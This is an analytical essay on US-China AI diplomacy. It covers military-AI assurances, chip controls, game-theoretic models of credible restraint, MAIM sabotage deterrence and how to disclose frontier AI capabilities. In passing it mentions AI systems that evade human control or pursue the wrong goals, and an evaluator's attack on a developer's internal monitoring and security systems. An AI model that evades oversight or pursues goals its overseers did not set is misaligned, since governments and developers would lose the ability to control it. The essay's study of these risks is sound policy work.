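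The difference over military use is more serious. Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific commitment. In 2024 both governments published the same point about nuclear weapons, which makes China's silence this time more noticeable. Even on Bessent's account, the words "involved" and "major" are vague. A human who approves a list of targets in seconds is involved in the decision, and each military can decide which of its operations are major.

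Trump's statements on AI rules seem to conflict. On the day of the meeting, he told the assembled leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, which he thought could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, he said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up common safety rules, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants a bilateral arrangement instead of a global one, but a Chinese official could still wonder how firm the commitment is.

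Trump also gave Xi a more personal assurance, telling him that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This is of limited comfort to a government that must plan for his successor. In comments on the September summit reported by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, valued the leaders' friendship but thought that the working groups and military contacts could make stability last longer.

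### Did the November talks take place?

There is no public sign that the experts held a separate session in November. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date. The experts may have met without an announcement, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November round. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or rules for the channel.

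The agreement on military AI has just as little detail. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Their next known opportunity to do so is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. They will also have tariffs to settle, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

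### Chip controls on the day of the summit

On 16 November, while the United States was preparing these assurances, its Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Also on 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

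Since late 2025 the United States has partly eased its restrictions on chip sales to China by letting Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, there under licence. But AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying there was a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips. If he is right, the concession offers China less than it appears to, and Beijing is preparing for the possibility that the United States might withdraw it.

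American officials also have complaints. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Before the September summit, AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed allegations of technology copying among the main disputes. Washington was also still trying to restore normal shipments of rare earths, minerals needed for many electronics, after China restricted their export. In November a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy led Nvidia's chief executive to resign, although Bessent said the subject did not come up in Shenzhen. Each government can therefore justify its own measures by what the other has done, as is usual in a security dilemma.

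A hypothetical calculation shows how such mixed signals combine. Beijing initially sees a 0.5 probability that the United States is hostile. It thinks a benign United States would promise human control of military AI with probability 0.9, and a hostile one with probability 0.8, since the promise is easy to make. The promise therefore lowers Beijing's estimate of hostility to about 0.47. Beijing also thinks a hostile United States would tighten chip controls just before a summit with probability 0.9, and a benign one with probability 0.6. If the United States does both, Beijing's estimate rises to about 0.57, higher than at the start.

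If Beijing instead believed that a benign United States would be just as likely as a hostile one to tighten the controls, the new rule would leave its suspicion at 0.47. The effect of the chip rule therefore depends heavily on whether China regards it as ordinary competition or as preparation for coercion. In either case, the promise does not bring China's suspicion close to 0.3, the level at which the rival in the first worked example stopped racing.

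### Should the talks include chips?

Bessent argues that chips should not affect the agreement on military AI. He said a rule that no major military operation should start without a human had "nothing to do with competition." Both countries would suffer if software started a war by mistake, however many chips each has.

The Geneva talks give a practical reason to keep AI safety and export controls separate. If China can raise export controls whenever the Americans want to discuss dangerous models, the safety talks may make no progress until the governments settle the much harder dispute over chips. China could also ask for chips in return for cooperation that serves its own interests. And an administration that thinks its lead protects the country will not give up part of that lead for a promise it cannot check.

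Chinese officials judge American assurances partly by the export controls. In his remark about guarding against each other, Xi treated access to technology as a measure of good faith, much as Gorbachev judged Reagan's offer to share missile defence by what the United States was willing to export. On this view, a country that says it wants to manage common risks while cutting off its partner's computing power is trying to make its advantage permanent. Talks about AI safety that leave the controls in place may therefore strike Beijing much as the THAAD briefing did.

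Some Chinese commentary is more positive. Yuyuan Tantian reported that people involved in the discussions in both countries were more optimistic than a few months earlier and thought California might be able to move first if the federal government was slow. But it asked for AI to be part of wider US-China exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a voice for other nations. This request is closer to Mao Ning's complaint about small circles than to Bessent's separate agenda. Outside the governments, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the new chip curbs to test the improvement in relations.

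So far the dispute over chips has not stopped the two governments from talking. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while strict controls were in place, and Xi met Trump on the day the new rule took effect. This supports Bessent's view that limited cooperation can survive competition. But the agreements so far require little of either government, so mutual suspicion did not prevent them. Keeping the talks separate from the chip dispute will be harder if either country asks for a larger concession, such as access to the other's laboratories or a limit on how the other uses its most capable models.

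## Can a country promise restraint if AI may make it far stronger than its rivals?

Washington and Beijing have so far made each other few promises that would be hard to keep. A harder promise would be about how a country would use a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. If China believed that AI was about to give the United States such a lead, it might consider *preventive action*, meaning sabotage or an attack to stop the United States from becoming stronger. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make such action less likely by showing that it would not threaten China's survival even if AI made that easy.

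The proposed restraint rules out only threats to a country's existence. China could believe the promise completely and still expect American pressure over Taiwan or trade, so the promise might prevent a war without stopping an arms race.

### Why a great lead weakens a promise

Patell and Guest describe a *power shift problem*, in which penalties that look large today may look small beside what a country could gain with powerful AI. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit a sum equal to 5% of its current economy if it broke its word. If AI then made the economy ten times larger, that sum would be only 0.5% of it.

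The damage to a country's reputation from breaking a promise may shrink in the same way. States keep promises partly because they will need each other again, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need anyone. American voters might also forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest think breaking a promise would still do the United States some harm, because it might prefer outgrowing its rivals peacefully to ruling them as a tyrant. But they doubt this would be enough to convince an adversary.

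A record of restraint is also weaker evidence when a country may become far stronger than its rivals. Cebul and colleagues found that such a record made a strong China's assurances more believable, but the China described in their survey still faced rivals that could resist it. A country's behavior while others can resist it may be a poor guide to what it would do if nobody could stop it.

The *type shift problem* is that a country's intentions may change before it gets the advantage. Voters may choose a more aggressive government, or the same officials may want more once they can have more. Most signalling models, including Kydd's, assume that a benign state stays benign. A rival has particular reason to doubt that assumption with powerful AI, because no official has ever held that much power, so none has a record of handling it well.

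### The leader, the rival and the promise

Patell and Guest adapt earlier models of threats and preventive war into a game between a leader in AI and its rival:

1. Chance makes the leader benign or hostile, and only the leader knows which.
2. The leader sends a signal, such as a promise with a penalty for breaking it.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to take preventive action. If it does, the game ends in a conflict that hurts both.
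4. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

In an example with hypothetical numbers, each side loses 30 in a conflict. A hostile leader gains 100 from dominating the rival, while a benign one gains nothing. The rival loses 150 if it is dominated. If the rival waits and the leader holds back, both get 0.

Without a useful signal, the rival compares a certain loss of 30 from conflict with the risk of losing 150 if it waits and the leader is hostile. It attacks if it puts the chance of hostility above 0.2, because the expected loss from waiting is then more than 0.2 × 150 = 30.

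### Why spending heavily fails

The leader might try to reassure its rival by incurring a sunk cost up front. A benign leader would give up at most 30 for peace, since that is what it would lose in a conflict. A hostile leader would give up as much as 130, because peace would spare it that loss and also let it gain the 100 from domination. A hostile leader would therefore match any sacrifice a benign one was willing to make, and only a hostile leader would make a sacrifice of 50.

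This reverses what Kydd's theory requires, since the hostile state is more willing to pay. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the leading state owes them whether or not it keeps its word. Patell and Guest allow that a large expense could indirectly strengthen a promise if voters would resent their government for throwing away what they had paid for.

### How large must the penalty be?

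A penalty that applies only if the leading country exploits its advantage can work, because it changes what that country, if hostile, wants to do in the last step.

| Penalty for breaking the promise | Hostile leader's payoff if it breaks the promise | Its payoff if it keeps the promise | Its choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | Exploits its advantage |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Has no reason to exploit it |
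| 130 | −30 | 0 | Holds back |

A penalty of 20 has no effect. Both types of leader make the promise, because the penalty applies only if they break it, and a hostile leader then breaks it. The rival knows this, so it still attacks if its suspicion is above 0.2.

With a penalty of 100, even a hostile leader gains nothing by breaking its word, and a slightly larger penalty would make it strictly prefer to hold back. The rival never learns which type of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to know in order to wait safely. This differs from the usual case, where pooling (both types acting alike) makes it harder for a state to reassure others.

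Getting the two types to reveal themselves is harder. A penalty of 130 is not enough by itself, because a hostile leader can make the promise, keep it and get 0 rather than lose 30 in a conflict. Patell and Guest therefore consider a hostile leader that also suffers if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will build its own powerful AI and catch up.

Suppose the hostile leader would lose 40 by keeping its promise and leaving its advantage unused. It would lose 30 by breaking the promise. Since it would also lose 30 in a conflict, it gains nothing by promising and can refuse. A benign leader still promises and lives in peace. In general, the promise separates the two types of leader only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination plus the loss from conflict (130 here), and the hostile leader would rather fight than leave its advantage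 unused.

Separation lets the rival learn whether the leader is hostile, but it also means war whenever the leader is hostile. A government that mainly wants to avoid preventive action should therefore prefer a penalty that both types accept. The size of the penalty depends on how badly a hostile leader wants to use its advantage. If the leader lost 10 by leaving it unused, the penalty would have to be 110 instead of 100.

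It would be hard to find something worth 100 to a country that could dominate the world, and somebody able to take it away. A deposit that the leader recovers only by keeping its word would not depend on angry voters or allies, but it would have to be just as large. Patell and Guest also discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make domination impossible rather than penalize it. If the rival could be sure of them, these would remove the leader's choice in the last step and reassure the rival completely. But even AI without obviously dangerous abilities might contribute to research that produced new weapons.

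### What if a benign leader turns hostile?

Patell and Guest extend the game by adding a chance, p, that a benign leader becomes hostile after it has sent its signal. They conclude that the rival will wait only if p is at most the loss from conflict divided by the loss from being dominated, a ratio of 0.2 in the example. If each presidential election had a one in ten chance of bringing in a government that stayed hostile, the chance of this happening before the advantage arrived would be 19% with two elections, which the rival could tolerate, and 27% with three, which it could not.

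Patell and Guest present this as a threat to the outcome in which both types accept a large penalty, but under their own payoffs that outcome would probably survive. A penalty of 100 restrains a leader that turns hostile later just as well as one that was hostile from the start. The penalty would fail only if the leader also came to value domination more highly, say at 200.

Changing intentions do more damage to signals that reveal only what a government wants now, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint. They also weaken the separating outcome. A leader might promise restraint in good faith, with a penalty of 130 for breaking the promise, and later become the kind that loses 40 by holding back. That leader would then break the promise, because doing so would lose only 30.

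### How doubt helps, and what a disclosure does to it

The game assumes the leader will certainly get a decisive advantage if nobody attacks it. Patell and Guest think the measures they propose would probably not fully reassure a rival convinced of this and of American hostility. But they expect real governments to be much less certain.

A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible at all. A country has one only if it can limit its enemies' retaliation to harm it could accept, which is hard to do against a nuclear power. In their papers on the AI race, Kreps and colleagues debate whether artificial general intelligence would change the nuclear balance. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the existence of the United States, partly because of American nuclear weapons. The same reasoning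 should reassure China somewhat, though less if it fears that its smaller arsenal might not survive an attack.

A rival may also doubt that the leader can get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that this may require a lead of many generations of AI, rather than one or two. Rivals could shorten the lead by stealing the leader's models. Very fast progress might not give the leader an advantage either, because it would raise the risk of the leader losing control of its own AI.

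A disclosure can remove some of this doubt. In the next table, the rival calculates its expected loss by multiplying the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, the chance that the leader would abuse that advantage, and the loss of 150. The rival attacks if the result is above 30. The leader has not offered a penalty large enough to bind itself.

| Situation | Chance of a decisive advantage | Chance of abuse | Expected loss from waiting | Rival's choice |
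| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before a disclosure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 22.5 | Waits |
| After a disclosure | 0.7 | 0.5 | 52.5 | Attacks |
| After a disclosure with reassurance | 0.7 | 0.25 | 26.25 | Waits |

Before the disclosure, the rival would have waited even if it put the chance of abuse at 0.65. Afterwards, it waits only if it puts that chance below about 0.29. The leader therefore has to give much stronger evidence of its intentions, even though they have not changed.

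The rival's loss also depends on how long the advantage would last. If the rival expected to catch up within a few years, its loss from being dominated might be 60 instead of 150. Its expected loss after the disclosure would then be 21, and it would wait even without reassurance. The stronger country would also have to keep its promise only until the rival caught up. Evidence that a lead is temporary could therefore discourage a rival from attacking, although in the race models news of a narrow gap can make both sides take more risks.

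Reassurance can give away information. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but warn that a rival could conclude that such weapons are on the way. If such a measure lowered the chance of abuse in the example from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the chance of a decisive advantage from 0.3 to 0.45, the expected loss would rise from 22.5 to 27, even though the rival trusted the leader more. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because new oversight rules are only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. The risk is also smaller if the leader has already disclosed the capability, which is a reason to present disclosure and reassurance together.

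All these numbers are based on the assumption that preventive action would succeed at a cost of 30. If an attack might fail or lead to nuclear war, the rival would have to be much more suspicious before attacking. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree greatly about how likely preventive war is. If the risk is very low, a promise of restraint can do little to reduce it, though it may still discourage a frightened rival from developing AI recklessly.

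### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base restraint on threats instead of trust. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to monopolise superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could covertly spoil a rival's training runs, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If each state expects sabotage, none should dare to seek a monopoly.

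In terms of the game, MAIM implies that the rival will attack regardless of what the leader promises, so the leader should not pursue the advantage at all. This avoids both of the problems Patell and Guest describe, because the rival never has to judge the leader's intentions. Patell and Guest object that a later article by Hendrycks and Khoja assumes states cannot trust a rival with such AI and does not consider whether the rival could earn that trust.

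Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr returned to it in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Schelling's threat "one more step and I shoot" works because both people can see a step. AI progress has no such obvious point at which to attack, because it consists of many small advances that each government could interpret differently.

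Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of its nuclear model. Cold War peace depended on neither superpower being able to win by striking first, but MAIM requires both rivals to stay ready to strike first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence. They think it could allow more time for safety work, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage was close. But they expect its effect to be temporary, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. And if companies learned to protect themselves against cyberattacks and sabotage, only missile strikes would remain a credible threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system there.

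Hendrycks and colleagues also see the danger of mistakes, and recommend transparency similar to Open Skies. But under MAIM, disclosing progress could give a rival a list of targets. MAIM therefore also needs an assurance from the state that threatens sabotage. A leader would have reason to disclose only if that state made clear which kinds of progress it would tolerate and could be trusted to leave those projects alone.

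*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. "Wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse. This supports the prediction that rivals will turn to sabotage, but gives little reason to hope that the threat of sabotage alone will restrain them. Root finds more room for cooperation after adding dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue the wrong goals.

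Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a more hopeful result with different payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a promise from the rival cannot help. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because of catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage.

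With the new payoffs, a state that trusts its rival not to race loses nothing by holding back. If it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing too (1 instead of 0). Reassurance can make a difference here because each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But the payoffs are judgements about which outcomes are better, and a government that still expected a decisive advantage would reject them.

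### Making an advantage less decisive

Under Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr considers this resilience the most important part of the proposal, and accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

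The promise not to attack complements the one that Patell and Guest discuss. A country that is behind would promise not to sabotage the leader, and the leader would promise not to destroy that country, so each would have one less reason to break its promise.

Resilience also reduces how much a promise has to achieve. If better defences cut a hostile leader's gain from domination from 100 to 40, a penalty of 40 would restrain it. If they cut the rival's loss from 150 to 60, the rival would wait as long as it put the chance of abuse at 0.5 or less, even if it were certain the leader would get ahead.

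But these benefits depend on the rival's own defences. Protecting American power grids and data centres makes the United States safer from Chinese AI but leaves China just as exposed to American AI. It also weakens China's ability to sabotage American projects, and China might act before it loses that ability. To reassure China through resilience, the United States would have to accept stronger Chinese defences or even help build them, for instance by helping to fix software that both countries use.

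Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence emerging through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no country ever gains a sudden and complete lead. In February 2026 he thought leaders in both countries saw the competition roughly this way. He acknowledged that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared, which is what worries Hendrycks and colleagues. Resilience would still be useful then, but it might not be ready in time.

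In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to avoid disaster however AI develops. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Like MAIM, these measures don't require the United States to trust China's promises. But China may not be able to tell whether the countermeasures are purely defensive, and the United States could look more threatening if it were both hard to hurt and ahead in AI.

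Another option is a deliberate balance of AI capabilities, in which no country gets far enough ahead to dominate the others. If the balance held, no country would need to promise restraint, because none would have a decisive advantage to exploit. Patell and Guest treat this strategy as separate from restraint, but admit that the distinction is partly a matter of definition. If a country had AI powerful enough to dominate others but verifiably refrained from turning it into weapons, one could say either that it showed restraint or that it never had the advantage.

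Patell and Guest leave open whether a balance would be better than restraint. A balance would reassure China more, because China would not have to rely on the good intentions of future American governments. But the United States would have to give up more, since officials such as Bessent regard its lead as its best protection. A balance could also make the race more dangerous, since close rivals may take more risks.

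## What should a disclosure about frontier AI reveal, to whom and when?

A government that has a new AI capability must first decide whether to reveal it. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a trade-off between the political gain from showing a rival a secret military capability and the loss if the rival then learns to counter it. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they have other ways to do the same job and the rival would struggle to respond. For instance, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence messages. The method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications.

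The answer can change over time, as Austin Long explained in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast. In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to track Soviet missile submarines extremely secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a Soviet attack and thought the Soviet Union could counter the tracking fairly easily. After a spy ring led by John Walker gave the secret away, the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the ability, and admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they believed the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quieter submarines. A former official said the aim was to show the Soviets that the problem was too hard to solve.

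Long considers this disclosure fairly effective, but it came with no reassurance and concerned submarines that the Soviet Union needed for retaliation. Green and Long's trade-off includes what a state loses to countermeasures. A state that also wants to avoid a race has to weigh the rival's alarm as another drawback.

The case for disclosing an AI secret depends largely on whether it is a particular weakness or a general skill. If a model has found one flaw in a rival's network, the rival can repair it soon after learning of it, so Green and Long's reasoning favours secrecy. The model's skill at finding flaws is safer to reveal, because the rival would have to search all its software to remove the danger. Anthropic made roughly this division with Mythos. According to Ding, the company published summaries of the model's test results but shared the details of unrepaired flaws only with the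 people who could fix them.

### News that something is possible

A rival that cannot counter an AI capability may still copy it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory thinks it has a 20% chance of building an AI that can do a certain kind of research. The attempt would cost 30 and success would be worth 100, so the expected gain of 20 does not justify the attempt. If an American company announces that it has built such a system, the laboratory might raise its estimate to 80% and start at once. A laboratory that already put the chance at 60% would have started without the announcement.

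Rivals learn the most from news of a capability when it surprises them. OpenAI decided to work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough, which suggests that such news can redirect even a leading laboratory. Chinese developers would learn much less from a slightly higher score on a familiar test, since they are already trying to improve on that test.

Silence has risks too, because AI companies don't release everything they build. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use highly capable models for their own research with little outside oversight. Without disclosure, a rival has to guess how far these models are ahead of the public ones. A cautious rival that thinks the gap is equally likely to be 2 or 10 months will prepare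 for 10.

A country with a gap of 2 months could calm its rival by proving that the gap is that short. If countries with short gaps routinely did this, a rival would probably take silence as a sign of a long one. Proving a short gap is difficult, though, because reassurance often requires evidence that a country has nothing stronger than what it has shown. A demonstration can establish that the country has at least a certain capability, which is enough only for deterrence. Patell and Guest note that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. Checking for hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

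### How much detail?

In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) objects that there are options besides concealing and revealing. A navy can convince others that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding its missiles' technical data. A disclosure about AI can also stop at different levels of detail.

| What the state reveals | What this proves | What it gives away | What the rival may fear |
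| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That a capability exists | Little without evidence | That it is possible | The worst version it can imagine |
| A score on an agreed test | At least that level of skill | A target to aim for | Stronger models that nobody tested |
| Computing power used | The size of the effort | Research priorities and spending | A sprint, if the figure jumps |
| Methods | How the developer got the result | A way to reproduce it | Other countries copying it |
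| Weights | Nearly everything about that model | A permanent copy | Better models that the developer kept |

An announcement without details leaves the most to the imagination. Holmes recalls that the strategist Edward Luttwak observed that Soviet warships, with missiles and guns crowded on deck, looked more formidable than American ships, which carried better missiles inside the hull. An impressive video of an AI system could mislead a foreign government in the same way and start a race, even if the system hardly works.

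A test score gives the rival more definite information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report their internal models' scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming, but acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high for these tests to be informative.

Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. A government that shares its elicitation techniques may therefore improve its rival's AI, but if it keeps them secret, the rival can't tell how much more the model could do.

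Disclosing a test of cyberattack skills gives a rival a way to measure its own progress towards those skills, and may expose what the testers know about sensitive systems. Disclosing a test of how often a model produces false statements avoids both problems but does not deter anyone.

Disclosing how much computing power a training run used gives away less sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues think that methods for confirming these figures are unlikely to advance anybody's AI, though inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems. But the figures are hard to interpret. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a training run could match one 9 to 3,600 times larger from two years earlier.

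Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a company publicly reported a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors would feel they had to speed up their own research. They would have companies publish only relative or high-level figures and share the rest only with regulators and third parties.

Sharing methods or weights proves more, but it also hands over the capability. Once shared, weights cannot be recalled. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted. DeepSeek's release of R1 suggests that even this much openness may not reassure a rival government, which can examine the released model but not the company's next one.

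For the United States and China, the best compromise seems to be disclosing a score on a test that both already use and a rough figure for computing power. The two figures help to check each other, because a very high score from a supposedly small training run would need an explanation.

### The public, the rival or a third party

A public disclosure reaches allies and voters and makes a broken promise more embarrassing. But it also pressures the rival's leaders to respond visibly, and shows every other country and criminal group what is possible.

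Telling the rival government in confidence avoids these problems. The rival's leaders also hear the reassurance together with the threat, whereas Soviet broadcasters emphasised the threat in Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. Ding's confidential channel would not serve this purpose, since it keeps warnings from the rival altogether. The weakness of confidential briefing, as Patell and Guest note, is that a government can give private assurances without meaning them. A government could brief the rival first and publish a shorter version soon afterwards, with the same promise in both.

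An independent evaluator can examine material that neither the public nor a rival should see. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This is better evidence than a company's description of its own safeguards. However, the Chinese government would have no particular reason to trust an evaluator given access by an American company.

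*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a US-led project in which allies develop frontier AI together could also be the main channel for sharing information with adversaries. Adversaries might monitor the project remotely using zero-knowledge methods, which prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. But the project would continue to keep China away from the cutting edge of AI, so China would depend for reassurance on the organisation it had most reason to fear. A body that built no AI, or that had staff from both the US and China, would be more convincing.

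### Who should make the announcement?

American companies often know about a new AI capability before their government does, but a foreign government may not see the companies as independent of the state, as the Chinese military's interpretation of AlphaGo showed. Patell and Guest point out that the Pentagon has since given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, which makes ties between these companies and the government easier to believe.

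Companies also have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Ding reports that OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and a Chinese official could easily agree. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly complains that defence start-ups oversell their products to investors, while their videos and public tests help China model American capabilities. A rival may dismiss a company's talk of caution as advertising but still prepare for the capability, because ignoring a real capability would be a worse mistake than preparing for an exaggerated one.

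Only a government can promise how its armed forces and intelligence agencies will use an AI system. But the official who makes the promise may not know about every programme it covers. Green and Long explain that the United States protects many of its most sensitive military secrets through *special access programs*, which only a limited number of people know about, and that very few officials know about all of them. A diplomat could therefore sincerely deny the existence of a weapon that a rival's spies had already found. Patell and Guest suggest involving the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, who oversees such programmes, in the diplomacy.

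The best arrangement may be for the company to describe the capability and for the government to announce on the same day how it will and will not use it. The company would have to tell the government early and avoid boasting.

### Before, with or after?

Long thinks states gain most from revealing secret capabilities in peacetime. In a crisis, a rival may back down, repair the weaknesses it has just learned about and return to the dispute two years later. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu write that a state might still reveal a capability in a crisis as a substitute for military action, as a less risky form of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. In each case the opponent probably feels threatened already, so it has little reason to believe a reassurance.

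Even in peacetime, reassurance that comes months after a disclosure may be too late, because the rival may already have approved a response. Reassurance that comes before the disclosure is harder to dismiss as damage control, but a promise about an unannounced capability has to be vague and may tip off the rival.

New safeguards can also make rivals suspicious. The American defence secretary can waive normal reporting for a special access program, so that only a few leaders and staff of the relevant congressional committees hear about it. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon give up such waivers for weapons derived from AI, but a rival might wonder why it had suddenly done so. They also worry that if the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons, rivals could conclude that the government knew of new AI capabilities, and speed up their own work.

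Much of this danger comes from timing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States is close to a new AI weapon. It expects Washington to tighten its rules with a probability of 60% if the weapon is close and 20% if it is not. An unexpected tightening would then raise Beijing's estimate to 25%. If Congress instead required a review every two years, and the review was equally likely to tighten the rules in either case, a tightening would leave the estimate at 10%. A government therefore takes less risk if it adopts safeguards on a fixed timetable, or long before it has a weapon to hide.

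### Regular reports between governments

A fixed timetable would also make reports about capabilities less alarming. Barnett proposes that the United States and China share the locations of major AI data centres and updates on their internal capabilities. This would help each government judge whether the other was close to building a dangerous system, and prepare for later inspections. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Rivals may do better to report only every 90 days, because an unscheduled report would amount to announcing a breakthrough.

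Large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and can be photographed by satellite, so a list of them may give away little. Military data centres are more sensitive, and Barnett thinks governments may be unwilling to include them. A complete list would also help a government considering sabotage. As with Open Skies, the same rules could disadvantage one country much more than the other.

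Governments could also exchange warnings about particular dangers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system for the United States based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. People who discovered that an AI system could do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen, would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out. In one scenario, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use this ability to protect critical infrastructure.

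An American coordinator could forward some warnings to a Chinese counterpart, perhaps through the incident channel the two governments agreed to in 2026. But the domestic system relies on recipients using early warnings for defence. A Chinese agency that learned of a flaw before it was fixed could exploit it against American computers. If the coordinator waited until a fix was ready, Beijing would suspect that American agencies had been exploiting the flaw in the meantime. Warnings about AI systems that evade human control are easier to share, because neither government would gain from a loss of control.

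### Technology transfer and deception

Critics of such exchanges worry that safety information could make a rival's AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it whatever values the trainers prefer, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. Research into how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. And a country with safer AI might use it in riskier ways. The United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches, but withheld it from Pakistan, partly because officials feared better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

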